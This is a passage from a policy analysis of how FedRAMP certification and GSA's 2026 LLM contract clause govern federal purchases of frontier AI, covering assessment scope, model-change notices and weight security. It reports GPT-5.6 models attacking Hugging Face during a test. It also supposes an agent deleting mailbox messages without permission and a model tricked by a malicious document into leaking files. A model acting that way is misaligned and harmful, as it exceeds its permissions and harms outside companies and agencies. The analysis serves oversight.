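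In the Bedrock case, Amazon is the provider under FedRAMP. FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider responsible for everything in its certification package, including information supplied by third parties. Anthropic's obligations to Amazon are set by the agreement between the two companies. If FedRAMP wanted Anthropic to change something, it would have to impose a condition on Amazon and rely on Amazon to pass it on. FedRAMP's main sanction, revoking certification, would also be hard to use, because revoking a large cloud platform's certification over one model supplier would disrupt every agency that uses the platform.

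Agencies that reach models through a cloud host get only the ones the host has added. Anthropic's announcement for Amazon Bedrock listed two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

### The developer's own service

When an agency uses ChatGPT Enterprise directly from OpenAI, OpenAI is the provider and must meet the FedRAMP requirements itself. OpenAI also sells through hosts such as Amazon. According to OpenAI's table of products, its own service covers work at the Low and Moderate levels, while agencies that need High must use OpenAI's models in Amazon's government cloud. Amazon is therefore the company responsible to FedRAMP when agencies use those models with the most sensitive unclassified data.

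Google both develops and hosts its AI. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* (2026) lists Gemini for Government under both the Rev5 Class D certification of Google Cloud as a whole, which dates from 2019, and a separate 20x Class B certification.

Anthropic's status is less clear. The company describes Claude for Government as a standalone application authorised at FedRAMP High, but does not say which certification covers it. The FedRAMP Marketplace entry that FedScoop links to as Anthropic's was still listed as "Not yet certified" on 23 November 2026. These could both be true if Claude for Government runs under another company's certification. Claude Enterprise, the version Anthropic sells to businesses, has no FedRAMP authorisation.

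### How 20x differs from Rev5

On the older Rev5 route, a provider documents how it meets a long list of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 and usually needs an agency sponsor. The sponsor must complete its own authority to operate and send FedRAMP the signed letter before the provider can apply. This was a serious obstacle for new companies because an agency had to do months of work for a product it could not yet use widely. In August 2026, FedRAMP opened two temporary exceptions, one for Rev5 providers that had lost a sponsor and one for those that had already passed a readiness review.

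On the 20x route, the provider applies to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor, and shows that it meets the Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security outcome. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators in ten groups. One requires that "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification." Others concern logging changes, limiting each user's access to what the job requires, and testing whether the provider can recover from an incident. FedRAMP links all but one of the indicators to controls in SP 800-53, so 20x changes the form of the evidence more than the subjects it covers.

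Suppose an agency wants to know whether a provider's staff can log in with only a password. Under Rev5, the provider describes its login procedure and an assessor checks the description. Under 20x at Class C, the provider needs at least two automated checks. One might count the accounts that still accept a password alone, and another might attempt such a login on a test account. The provider also supplies six months of results, which could show a week when 30 accounts accepted a password alone, a lapse that a written description would probably miss.

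The requirements rise with the certification class:

| Requirement on the 20x route | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks for each indicator | Optional | At least 1, recommended | At least 2, mandatory | At least 4, mandatory |
| History of results | Optional | Recommended | 6 months | 18 months |
| Recent assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |

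A new service can get its first certification without the full history if it has the measurements in place and agrees to maintain them. Class A is even easier to get because a provider can rely on a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial security audit, and has to address only seven of the indicators. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026).

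The indicators are not as purely about outcomes as FedRAMP says. More than half call for the provider to "persistently" review something, such as its training, its recovery plans or its executives' support for security. An automated check can confirm that a review took place, but it may show little about whether the review found anything. The indicators on encryption and account management are much easier to measure.

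FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which will leave providers with little choice of route. FedRAMP planned to pilot 20x Class D, the top class, in late 2026 and open it in early 2027, so providers that want that class should have only a short time to choose between Rev5 and 20x.

### The AI prioritisation of August 2025

On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI chatbots. FedRAMP agreed within a week. GSA said the 20x pilot cut the process "from months to a few weeks" but acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect FedRAMP's other projects.

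To qualify for priority, a service had to offer conversational AI for routine use by federal workers and meet five criteria, which FedRAMP (2025) published on 18 August:

- Enterprise features. The service needed single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics. This tests whether an agency can manage thousands of users and cut off someone who leaves.
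- Data separation. The provider had to guarantee that model information from training on a customer's data would not leave the customer's environment without permission. This tests whether one agency's information could reach other customers through a model.
- Demand. At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had to want the service, or the CIO Council had to recommend it. This tests whether the review would be worth FedRAMP's time, which was part of what a sponsor used to show.
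- A place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. This tests whether agencies could buy the product as soon as it was certified.
- Readiness. The provider had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. This tests whether its security work was already largely done.

Only the first two criteria concern the product's design, and none concerns how the developer trains its models or what the models will do. FedRAMP used the criteria to decide which providers to prioritize. Those providers still had to meet the pilot's ordinary submission requirements, but they received extra help from FedRAMP and had no submission deadline.

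### Which developers have been certified?

OpenAI was first in the queue. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its priority list on 2 September 2025 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedScoop reported that the company had at one point asked USAID, its first enterprise customer in government, for help with the process. With priority status, OpenAI did not need an agency sponsor.

OpenAI planned to complete a Low certification by early November, within the two months that the criteria allowed, but missed that date. At the end of 2025, GSA still expected the first three prioritised AI services to finish in January 2026 (*AI in Action*, 2025).

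The government shutdown from 1 October to mid-November caused part of the delay, because FedRAMP could not meet with providers during that time. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* also cites unexpected demand, as the program had received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing only 13 in that phase. The delay is therefore poor evidence that FedRAMP held OpenAI to a demanding standard.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate certification, now called Class C, for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, which lets agencies build its models into their own software. Google had received its 20x certification for Gemini for Government on 21 January, at Class B, which Google Cloud describes as intended for unclassified information with minimal sensitivity.

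Both were pilot certifications, which FedRAMP granted while it was writing the final rules. According to MeriTalk, 26 companies received one, and the final rules require more assurance than the pilot did. Since 21 October 2026, FedRAMP has labelled pilot certifications separately on its Marketplace.

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, was the first company to obtain a full Class C certification under the final rules. According to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), it was first certified on 1 February and received its new status on 28 October. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that nobody yet had a full Class B or Class D certification on the 20x route. Nearly 100 products had entered the pipeline, including Anthropic's.

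The table gives the latest dated position of each developer's own service before December 2026.

| Developer | Service | 20x status | Position on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, pilot | 3 November |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Class B, pilot (also covered by Google Cloud's Rev5 Class D) | 3 November |
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, full | 3 November |
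| Anthropic | Marketplace entry with no class stated | Not yet certified | 23 November |

A listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace is a modest step, since providers must be listed before they apply. Anthropic's listing had no agency authorizations. But Amazon and Google already host Claude at FedRAMP's High level, so Anthropic can wait for its own certification without giving up the federal market.

### Did speed weaken the government's hand?

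The government sought these products before it had settled the conditions for them. GSA (2025) announced a heavily discounted deal for ChatGPT Enterprise on 6 August 2025, twelve days before FedRAMP published the priority criteria and months before OpenAI had a certification. Google's Gemini for Government went on offer that month, while Google was still evaluating its compliance strategy for the new platform, FedScoop reported. GSA negotiated these deals and also houses FedRAMP, so it was both promoting the products and responsible for judging their security.

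A buyer has less bargaining power when the supplier knows that a refusal would embarrass the buyer too. FedRAMP hurried the process for AI companies by reordering its queue and using pilot certifications, which let agencies start using the products before the final rules existed. But it did not write weaker security rules for those companies.

FedRAMP defends 20x partly by citing the failings of the old route. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final approvals took more than a year and sometimes close to two. A provider's documents could be out of date by the time an agency read them, whereas automated checks keep running after certification. FedRAMP therefore considers measured outcomes better evidence than narrative descriptions. It also rejects the charge that 20x was rushed, noting that more than 17 months passed between the announcement and the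 first Class A certification.

The old route's record partly supports this. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. Reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", partly because Microsoft had not supplied proper documentation. After years of paperwork, FedRAMP still lacked the information it needed but was unwilling to refuse approval.

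Critics instead conclude from the same case that FedRAMP needs more people who can challenge a supplier. FedRAMP was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, and told ProPublica that it now works "with an absolute minimum of support staff". Former employees called it little more than a rubber stamp for the industry. Over roughly the same period, its approvals rose from 49 in all of fiscal 2024 to 114 by July of fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop.

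Mill, an official who worked at GSA and co-wrote memorandum M-24-15, told ProPublica that the public does not expect FedRAMP to be "just a paper-pusher" when a security problem arises. Agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews of their own, and the system then depends on the provider's claims and on assessors that the provider hires and pays. The 20x route keeps that arrangement for Classes B to D, although Google Cloud lists FedRAMP itself as the assessor of its pilot certification.

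FedRAMP is probably right that a live measurement is harder to fake than a written description, at least for indicators that can be measured easily. But the provider designs the checks, and a person still has to notice when one measures the wrong thing, which a smaller staff has less time to do. FedRAMP granted an initial 12 pilot certifications from the 13 reviews it finished in the first phase, but this could mean either that the applicants were well prepared or that the reviewers were lenient.

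FedRAMP also says that agencies already use pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this properly. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listed two authorizations for that product in September 2026. A regulator that does not know how many agencies depend on a product will find it hard to judge how much revoking its certification would disrupt them.

AI developers have been willing to do a fair amount of work to get FedRAMP certification. OpenAI runs a separate version of its products for FedRAMP customers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, this version has fewer features than the commercial one and a designated address for government API requests. This is evidence that the government has some leverage over developers as a buyer, but the leverage is limited, since OpenAI's commercial customers may see no benefit from the separate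 version. OpenAI says it is narrowing the gap between the two versions.

Certification also did little to delay new models. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had added its GPT-5.6 models to the certified service, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

FedRAMP will have a chance to tighten its conditions in 2027. Existing 20x providers must follow the final rules from 1 January, but they have a grace period until their first independent assessment that begins after that date. Perplexity has shown that an AI company can meet those rules at Class C. If OpenAI or Google fell short, FedRAMP would have to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping a product that federal workers already use every day.

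## What does FedRAMP check in an AI service, and what does it leave out?

FedRAMP checks whether a cloud service protects the information that agencies put into it. In an AI service, the checks cover the prompts and files that federal workers submit and the computers that process them. FedRAMP involves much less scrutiny of what makes a frontier model valuable to a thief or dangerous to outsiders, including most copies of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the systems on which the developer trains and tests it, and its capabilities.

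### The assessment-scope rule

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, requires a provider to identify every resource "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect whether that data stays confidential, intact and available. Those resources make up the assessment scope, and FedRAMP treats them as the service it certifies.

FedRAMP (2026) defines the terms in this test broadly. "Federal customer data" means whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service, but not account information or usage statistics that the provider generates. To "handle" data means taking any action with it, from displaying it to deleting it. "Likely" requires only a reasonable degree of probability. The resources a provider must consider include people and policies as well as machines, so an engineer with administrator access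 can be in scope.

A memo that an agency employee pastes into a chatbot clearly meets the definition of federal customer data. It is less clear whether the model's summary of the memo does, because the agency did not supply it. This probably matters little in practice, since a system that holds the summary will usually hold the memo too.

The provider draws the boundary of the assessment. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, says the rule gives providers this authority. FedRAMP never finished its earlier draft guidance because the people involved could not agree on how much protection different kinds of data needed. FedRAMP expects assessors to examine every applicable rule, including this one, so the provider's decision is not final. But the word "likely" in the rule leaves room for honest disagreement, and FedRAMP wants providers to keep the scope narrow enough to exclude components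 that do not affect the service's security.

### Applying the rule to an AI developer

The table applies the rule to a typical service whose provider also trains the model. It does not describe any company's certified scope. Agencies can get OpenAI's, for example, through its Trust Portal. The rule does not mention model weights, training or a model's behaviour, so the last four rows are inferences from its wording.

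| Item | Status | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency prompts and files | Covered | Agency users supply them to the service | Text of the rule and definitions |
| Serving system (the computers and software that run the model for users) | Covered | It handles every prompt | Text of the rule and definitions |
| Model weights on the serving system | Covered | The service uses them to process agency data, and an intruder who altered them could corrupt its answers | Inference |
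| Copies of the weights elsewhere in the company | Outside, unless the service loads its model from them | A separate research copy neither handles agency data nor affects it | Inference |
| Training and testing systems | Arguable | They are in scope if they use agency data, and perhaps if an intruder could use them to plant a flaw in the model agencies receive; an isolated test system is outside | Inference |
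| The model's own behaviour | Mostly outside | It matters to FedRAMP only where it could expose, alter or block access to agency data | Inference |

Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model in three places: the servers that answer agencies' questions, a release store from which those servers load new versions, and a separate research cluster. The release store belongs in FedRAMP's scope because an intruder who altered the copy there could change the answers agencies receive. The developer can leave out the research cluster. But a thief would get the same model from any of the three, and would presumably choose the one with the weakest protection.

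Training systems are harder to classify. OpenAI says it does not train models on its FedRAMP customers' data, which removes the simplest reason to include its training systems. The other reason is that an intruder might train a model to give false answers on a certain subject, and the developer might deliver that model to agencies without noticing. A provider that tests its models carefully before release could argue that such tampering is not "likely" to affect agency data, but an assessor could reasonably disagree.

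FedRAMP's rules cover some of a model's behaviour, because the programme defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. If a malicious document could trick the model into sending one employee's files to a stranger, the provider would have to treat that as a vulnerability. Giving a criminal good advice on breaking into a bank would not count, because no control protecting agency data would have failed.

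FedRAMP explicitly excludes software that agencies install on their own machines, unless the provider shares responsibility for operating it. This could matter for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI offers FedRAMP customers a desktop application and a command-line tool for programming. The servers behind them should be in scope, but the parts that run on an employee's laptop may not be, depending on how much OpenAI manages them. The agency has to secure anything out of scope.

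FedRAMP is even less likely to cover a developer's own systems when the developer sells its model through a cloud host. The scope would then cover the weights on the host's servers, but probably not the machines the developer used to train the model. If a certified service sends agency data to another company's model, the service's provider must document how and why it uses that model and what it does to limit the risk. Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP has listed such outside resources on each service's Marketplace page.

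FedRAMP lets providers add a supplement about resources outside the scope of certification. An AI developer could presumably use it to describe the security of its research systems. Agencies could read the supplement, but FedRAMP would not certify anything described in it, and the developer would have to keep it clearly separate from the certified service.

### Protecting agency data is a different aim from controlling a model

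Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of an agency's information, and the main worries about frontier models can come true without compromising any of them.

The theft of a model's weights from a research cluster is the clearest example of a harm that FedRAMP leaves out. Every agency file stays private, intact and available when a spy copies the weights, but the theft harms the developer and anyone the spy later uses the model against.

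A model can have dangerous capabilities while working properly. If it can plan a serious cyberattack, encrypting every file on its servers and logging every visitor does not reduce that ability. A harmless model on an insecure server, meanwhile, should fail FedRAMP's assessment.

FedRAMP's aim covers only some unauthorised actions by a model. If an agency lets an AI agent manage a mailbox and the agent deletes messages without permission, the agency loses data it needed. But a model that breaks into an unrelated company harms that company, which falls outside FedRAMP's test because the test concerns harm to federal customer data.

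Providers must report an incident to FedRAMP if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the 2026 rules dropped an earlier duty to report "potential" losses. Under this rule, a developer would not have to report the theft of a research copy of its model. It would have to report a theft from the serving system only if the intruder had probably also reached agency data. FedRAMP certification therefore does not ensure that the government will learn of the theft of a model it uses, although a contract or another law might.

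FedRAMP can still improve the protection of weights indirectly. A login system that controls both the serving system and the research cluster is in scope, because an intruder who took it over could reach agency data. Stricter login checks would then protect the research copies too. But companies also have a reason to keep federal work separate, since a smaller scope costs less to assess. OpenAI's FedRAMP versions have access restrictions beyond those on ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise. According to Schellman, FedRAMP does not want providers to spend time and money hardening services that neither touch federal data nor could affect it. Limiting the scope this way makes sense for protecting agency data, but it protects a model poorly when other copies sit on systems outside the scope.

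### Did FedRAMP have to review GPT-5.6?

In July 2026, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6 Sol's model family to agencies through its certified service, so the case shows what certification requires when a provider adds a new model.

Accounts of the timing differ. Kelley wrote on 4 August that the models reached agencies weeks after the attack, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers got them one day after the public release on 9 July. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, so the models would have reached the certified service just before it. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received them in late July.

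Under FedRAMP's rules, the answer is the same for either date. OpenAI obtained its certification in April, when it was offering agencies GPT-5.5, and it could add GPT-5.6 without asking FedRAMP to review the model first. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes likely to affect a service's security by risk and sets the notice a provider must give for each category.

| Type of change | FedRAMP's example involving AI | What the provider must do |
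|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects agency data in a new way, such as training on it | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again within 5 business days of finishing and of completing verification |
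| Change of certification class | None | Undergo a new assessment |

GPT-5.6 closely fits the example of an adaptive change. OpenAI held a pilot certification, so in July it was probably still under the pilot's version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, which has the same example and notice period. If OpenAI finished adding the models on 10 July, it had until 24 July to tell FedRAMP and its agency customers.

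The notice must describe the change, the reason for it and any new risks. It must include a business or security impact analysis and the name of the person who approved the change. FedRAMP also expects the provider to verify that the service still works and is securely configured. These rules did not require OpenAI to test what GPT-5.6 could do, show FedRAMP the results of such tests, or wait for anyone's approval.

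The provider decides which type of change it is making but must keep records of the decision for FedRAMP to inspect. If OpenAI had classified the addition of GPT-5.6 as transformative, it would have had to give its first notice in late May, about a month before it unveiled the models to selected partners. It still would not have needed permission. FedRAMP recommends that an outside assessor review a transformative change in advance, but only if some of the security decisions need human judgement. An agency that objected could presumably keep its staff off the new model or stop using the service.

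Smaller updates may arrive without notice, because FedRAMP exempts normal fixes and improvements that a provider makes as part of a regular development cycle. It does not say whether a retrained version of an existing model qualifies for this exemption. A provider that updated its models every few weeks could reasonably argue that it does, even if the new version behaved differently. Loosening a model's refusals of dangerous requests might not count as a significant change at all, because FedRAMP uses that term only for changes likely to affect the system's security or privacy.

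FedRAMP can require a provider to delay a change or get approval in advance, but only as a condition of a corrective action plan or another agreement. None of the public notices it issued between July and mid-November 2026 was about OpenAI's certification. Under the programme's rules, its director, Waterman, had little power to back up his July warning to companies with poor security, unless the failure in OpenAI's test system had also put agency data at risk.

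### Why FedRAMP gave up advance approval

FedRAMP used to make providers request permission for significant changes. *Delivering Significant Change* (FedRAMP, 2026) calls this one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. A company that had to wait for federal approval would not want its commercial customers to wait as well. OMB had already told FedRAMP, in memorandum M-24-15, to develop a process that did not require advance approval.

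This reasoning works well for ordinary software, where slow approval leaves agencies with old versions that may have flaws the provider has already fixed for everyone else. The reasoning is less convincing for AI models, because a new model can greatly change what a service can do while its servers, storage and logins stay the same. FedRAMP defines an adaptive change as one without substantive security risks that need in-depth assessment, and it gives new models as an example. It therefore largely assumes that models that do not exist yet will not pose such risks.

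FedRAMP could defend its approach in the example by arguing that its job is to protect agency data, and that a better model on the same servers does not obviously endanger that data. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that only answers questions, but weaker for an agent with access to an agency's files, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same access.

Agencies now get OpenAI's new models almost as soon as commercial customers do. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its FedRAMP API offered the latest model family and that new versions would be available as they came out. By November, the models listed for the FedRAMP API included every flagship GPT model in the commercial API. They also included models from Daybreak. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to roll out less restrictive cyber safeguards through that programme.

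The desktop product changed too. In October it supported only a command-line coding tool, and the desktop application was in limited rollout. In November it had automations, plug-ins and a "Work mode". If any of these used agency data in a new way, OpenAI should have treated the addition as transformative and given advance notice. FedRAMP is therefore more likely to hear in advance about a new way to use a model than about a much more capable model.

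The government examined GPT-5.6 before its release, but not through FedRAMP. According to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, OpenAI postponed the general release in June at the request of federal officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, then evaluated the model. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. FedRAMP's significant-change rules do not require such a test or make a certification depend on its result.

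### Class C and RAND's security levels

The American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attack that the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime groups, and threats from insiders |
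| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

FedRAMP's classes measure the evidence a provider supplies, such as automated checks and their results, so they do not correspond to these levels. OpenAI holds a pilot Class C certification, but FedRAMP does not define that class by an attacker the provider must be able to defeat. An agency therefore cannot tell from the certification whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

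The two schemes call for some of the same precautions, such as limiting each employee's access. They differ most in which systems they cover. RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people who can reach them. A developer could obtain Class C for a well-run serving system even if hundreds of researchers could copy the same weights from elsewhere in the company. A developer that protects its weights well could still fail to get Class C because it had not built the automated checks.

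Moving up to Class D would give the government more and better evidence from the provider about the serving system, but no more information about the research copies, because the same assessment-scope rule applies to Classes B, C and D. An agency concerned about theft of the model would have to ask the developer about those copies separately.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST has been working on overlays to bring AI-specific safeguards into the federal system. Its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls covers information systems in general. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or use by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. An AI overlay could explain how ordinary controls on access and tampering apply to model weights.

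In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems. The developer overlay could matter most for frontier models, because it would cover the stage when a company creates the weights. The agent overlays could help agencies control what a model does with access to their systems.

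Publishing an overlay would not change any company's obligations. An agency could choose to use it when selecting controls for its own systems, or OMB could require agencies to do so. The overlay would become a condition of certification only if FedRAMP added it to its own rules. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which runs to 1 December, lists no such addition since the Consolidated Rules came out in June. FedRAMP plans to keep those rules in force until the end of 2028 and to change them as little as possible, so early adoption looks unlikely.

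If FedRAMP adopted an overlay, any new controls on model weights would still apply only within the assessment scope, which covers the copy that serves agencies and any store that supplies it. FedRAMP would also have to change the scope rule to cover a copy on a separate research cluster.

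## What do AI-specific contract rules add?

A contract can cover matters that FedRAMP leaves out, because a buyer and a supplier can agree to almost any lawful term. In 2026 GSA wrote clause 552.239-7001, which sets conditions for selling the government large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause mostly protects the data that agencies put into a model. It also requires suppliers to warn the government when a model changes or its safeguards weaken, which FedRAMP does not always require. Security for the model itself falls under a separate measure, section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, whose requirements do not bind any company until the Pentagon writes them into contracts.

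### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA released a first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June. It issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the June and September versions.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
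|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Any contract under which an LLM will process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Suppliers further down the chain | The contractor answers for the AI provider's compliance | Four companion clauses, one for each role in the supply chain | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data while doing AI work |
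| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident, as FISMA defines the term | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting an LLM used in the contract that may affect government data |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Detailed mandatory duties | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
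| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign components | Ban on foreign components dropped | Maximise use of US systems; disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

The final clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause will stand until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking with another round of public comment. It applies to new GSA solicitations issued from 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA will add the clause to its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts through mass modifications,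 so a developer's duties may depend on when GSA amends its contract.

GSA greatly narrowed the clause's scope after companies objected. The final clause doesn't cover a contractor's use of a chatbot for its own back-office work, even if the chatbot incidentally processes some government data. It also doesn't cover products with only a minor AI feature. But FedScoop notes that GSA expressly covered AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so a word processor may or may not be covered, depending on how much the AI matters to the purchase.

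### What survived on data

The ban on training is the firmest provision kept from the March version. A supplier may not use government data to train or improve a model for other customers unless the contract expressly authorises it. The final clause also generally requires government data to stay on agreed premises or on services with FedRAMP authorisation, and suppliers must keep it separate from other customers' data. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the data and document the deletion.

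GSA also addressed what a supplier can learn from how an agency uses AI. A sudden rise in one agency's questions about a company might reveal an investigation, even to someone who never reads the questions. The final clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

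Suppliers won more protection for their own property in the final clause. The June draft would have assigned the government any rights in improvements derived from government data. The final clause exempts "general capability gains" that do not incorporate, derive from or reveal that data. This exemption concerns ownership and does not lift the ban on training.

### Notice when a model changes

FedRAMP lets a provider report a new model after adding it, but the GSA clause requires notice beforehand. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists adding or replacing an LLM as an example of a "Material Change", for which a contractor must give 30 calendar days' advance written notice.

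GPT-5.6 reached federal customers through OpenAI's FedRAMP service in July 2026. Assuming OpenAI added the models on 10 July, a contract with the clause would have required it to tell the contracting officer by 10 June. FedRAMP's deadline for the same change was 24 July, more than six weeks later. OpenAI had not yet shown the models to selected partners on 10 June, so the clause could require a developer to tell the government about a product before announcing it.

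A second duty, which GSA kept from the March draft, requires the contractor to report within seven calendar days a change that materially increases a model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or makes it perform worse or less truthfully. In the March text, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change. A developer that made its model less likely to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks could therefore have to report the change to a GSA customer, even though FedRAMP might not treat it as significant.

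This information is useful to an agency, but the developer's only duty is to provide it. The developer does not need permission to weaken its guardrails, and the agency may learn of the change only after its staff have started using the changed model. The agency's remedy is to stop using the model. GSA strengthened that remedy between June and September by dropping the words that tied a suspension to unresolved performance problems.

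The March draft also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days. Under the final clause, a contractor whose supplier withdraws a model must tell the government within five business days after the supplier's notice and use best efforts to provide access to the successor.

### Reporting incidents

GSA narrowed the reporting duty in June and September to events that could harm the government's data. The June version could have required a report about a break-in at a distant supplier even if no agency files were involved. The final version covers incidents that "may affect" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. That is still somewhat broader than FedRAMP's test, which covers incidents that affected the data or are likely to.

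After the first report, the contractor must send daily updates until it resolves the incident. A report the contractor makes to FedRAMP or CISA can satisfy the clause if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

This duty would probably not cover the theft of a model's weights from a research cluster, and FedRAMP does not cover it either, so an agency that wants to know about such a theft needs a separate contract term.

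### The bar on refusing lawful requests

GSA's most contested idea appeared in its March draft clause, which gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the timing to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow use of its model for all lawful purposes.

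The bar would have worked unevenly because developers limit their models in more than one way. Some limits are outside the model, in usage policies, standing instructions sent with every request, or filters that block certain answers. Others come from the model's training. Under the draft, the bar did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful analysis, but apparently could have left the model unchanged if its training made it refuse the same analysis.

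The requirement to remove safeguards that obstructed lawful government work was also in tension with the developer's duty to tell GSA when it reduced its safeguards. The two can be reconciled if GSA wanted control over the limits on its own use, whether those limits were tightened or loosened.

The bar on refusals does not appear to have survived. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft. Mondaq, Legal 500, FedScoop and MeriTalk all describe the final clause without mentioning a bar on refusals, and it would be strange for all four to omit it. This is not proof, however, and Mondaq's comparison starts from the June text, so it might not mention something GSA had removed earlier or left unchanged.

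The final clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms, including a developer's usage policy, where the two conflict. The March licence would have created such a conflict with any policy against some lawful uses, and the clause would have overridden that policy. Without that licence or the bar on refusals, much of such a policy could stand, since nothing in the clause would contradict it.

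### Selling another company's model

Many companies that sell AI to agencies did not build the underlying model. Suppose a software firm wins a $2 million order, placed through GSA, for a tool that summarises letters from people appealing against benefit decisions. To summarise each letter, the firm sends it to a service run by a frontier developer that has no federal contract.

The clause applies, because the agency is buying the tool for its LLM and the letters go straight into the model. The firm has to make promises about events inside a company it does not control:

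| What the firm promises | What it can check itself | What it can learn only from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains on the letters without authorisation | Its own use of the letters | Whether the developer kept them out of its training data |
| It will report incidents within 72 hours of discovery | Attacks on its own tool | Whether an intruder reached the developer's servers |
| It will give 30 days' notice before replacing the model | Its own plans to switch models | The developer's release schedule |
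| It will report weakened guardrails within seven days | Results of its own tests | What the developer changed, and why |
| It will disclose changes made for foreign governments | Its own changes | The developer's dealings with those governments |
| It will delete the letters when the contract ends | Its own copies | Copies in the developer's caches and backups |

GSA recognised part of this problem. The separate deadline for withdrawn models starts with the developer's notice, because the firm could not have known sooner. The 72 hours for reporting a material violation of the clause start only when the contractor has actual knowledge of it. The deadline for security incidents is harder to manage. If the developer finds a break-in on Monday and tells the firm the following week, the firm can report within 72 hours of hearing, but the government still learns about it roughly a week late. A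 careful firm would make the developer promise to report break-ins to it within a day.

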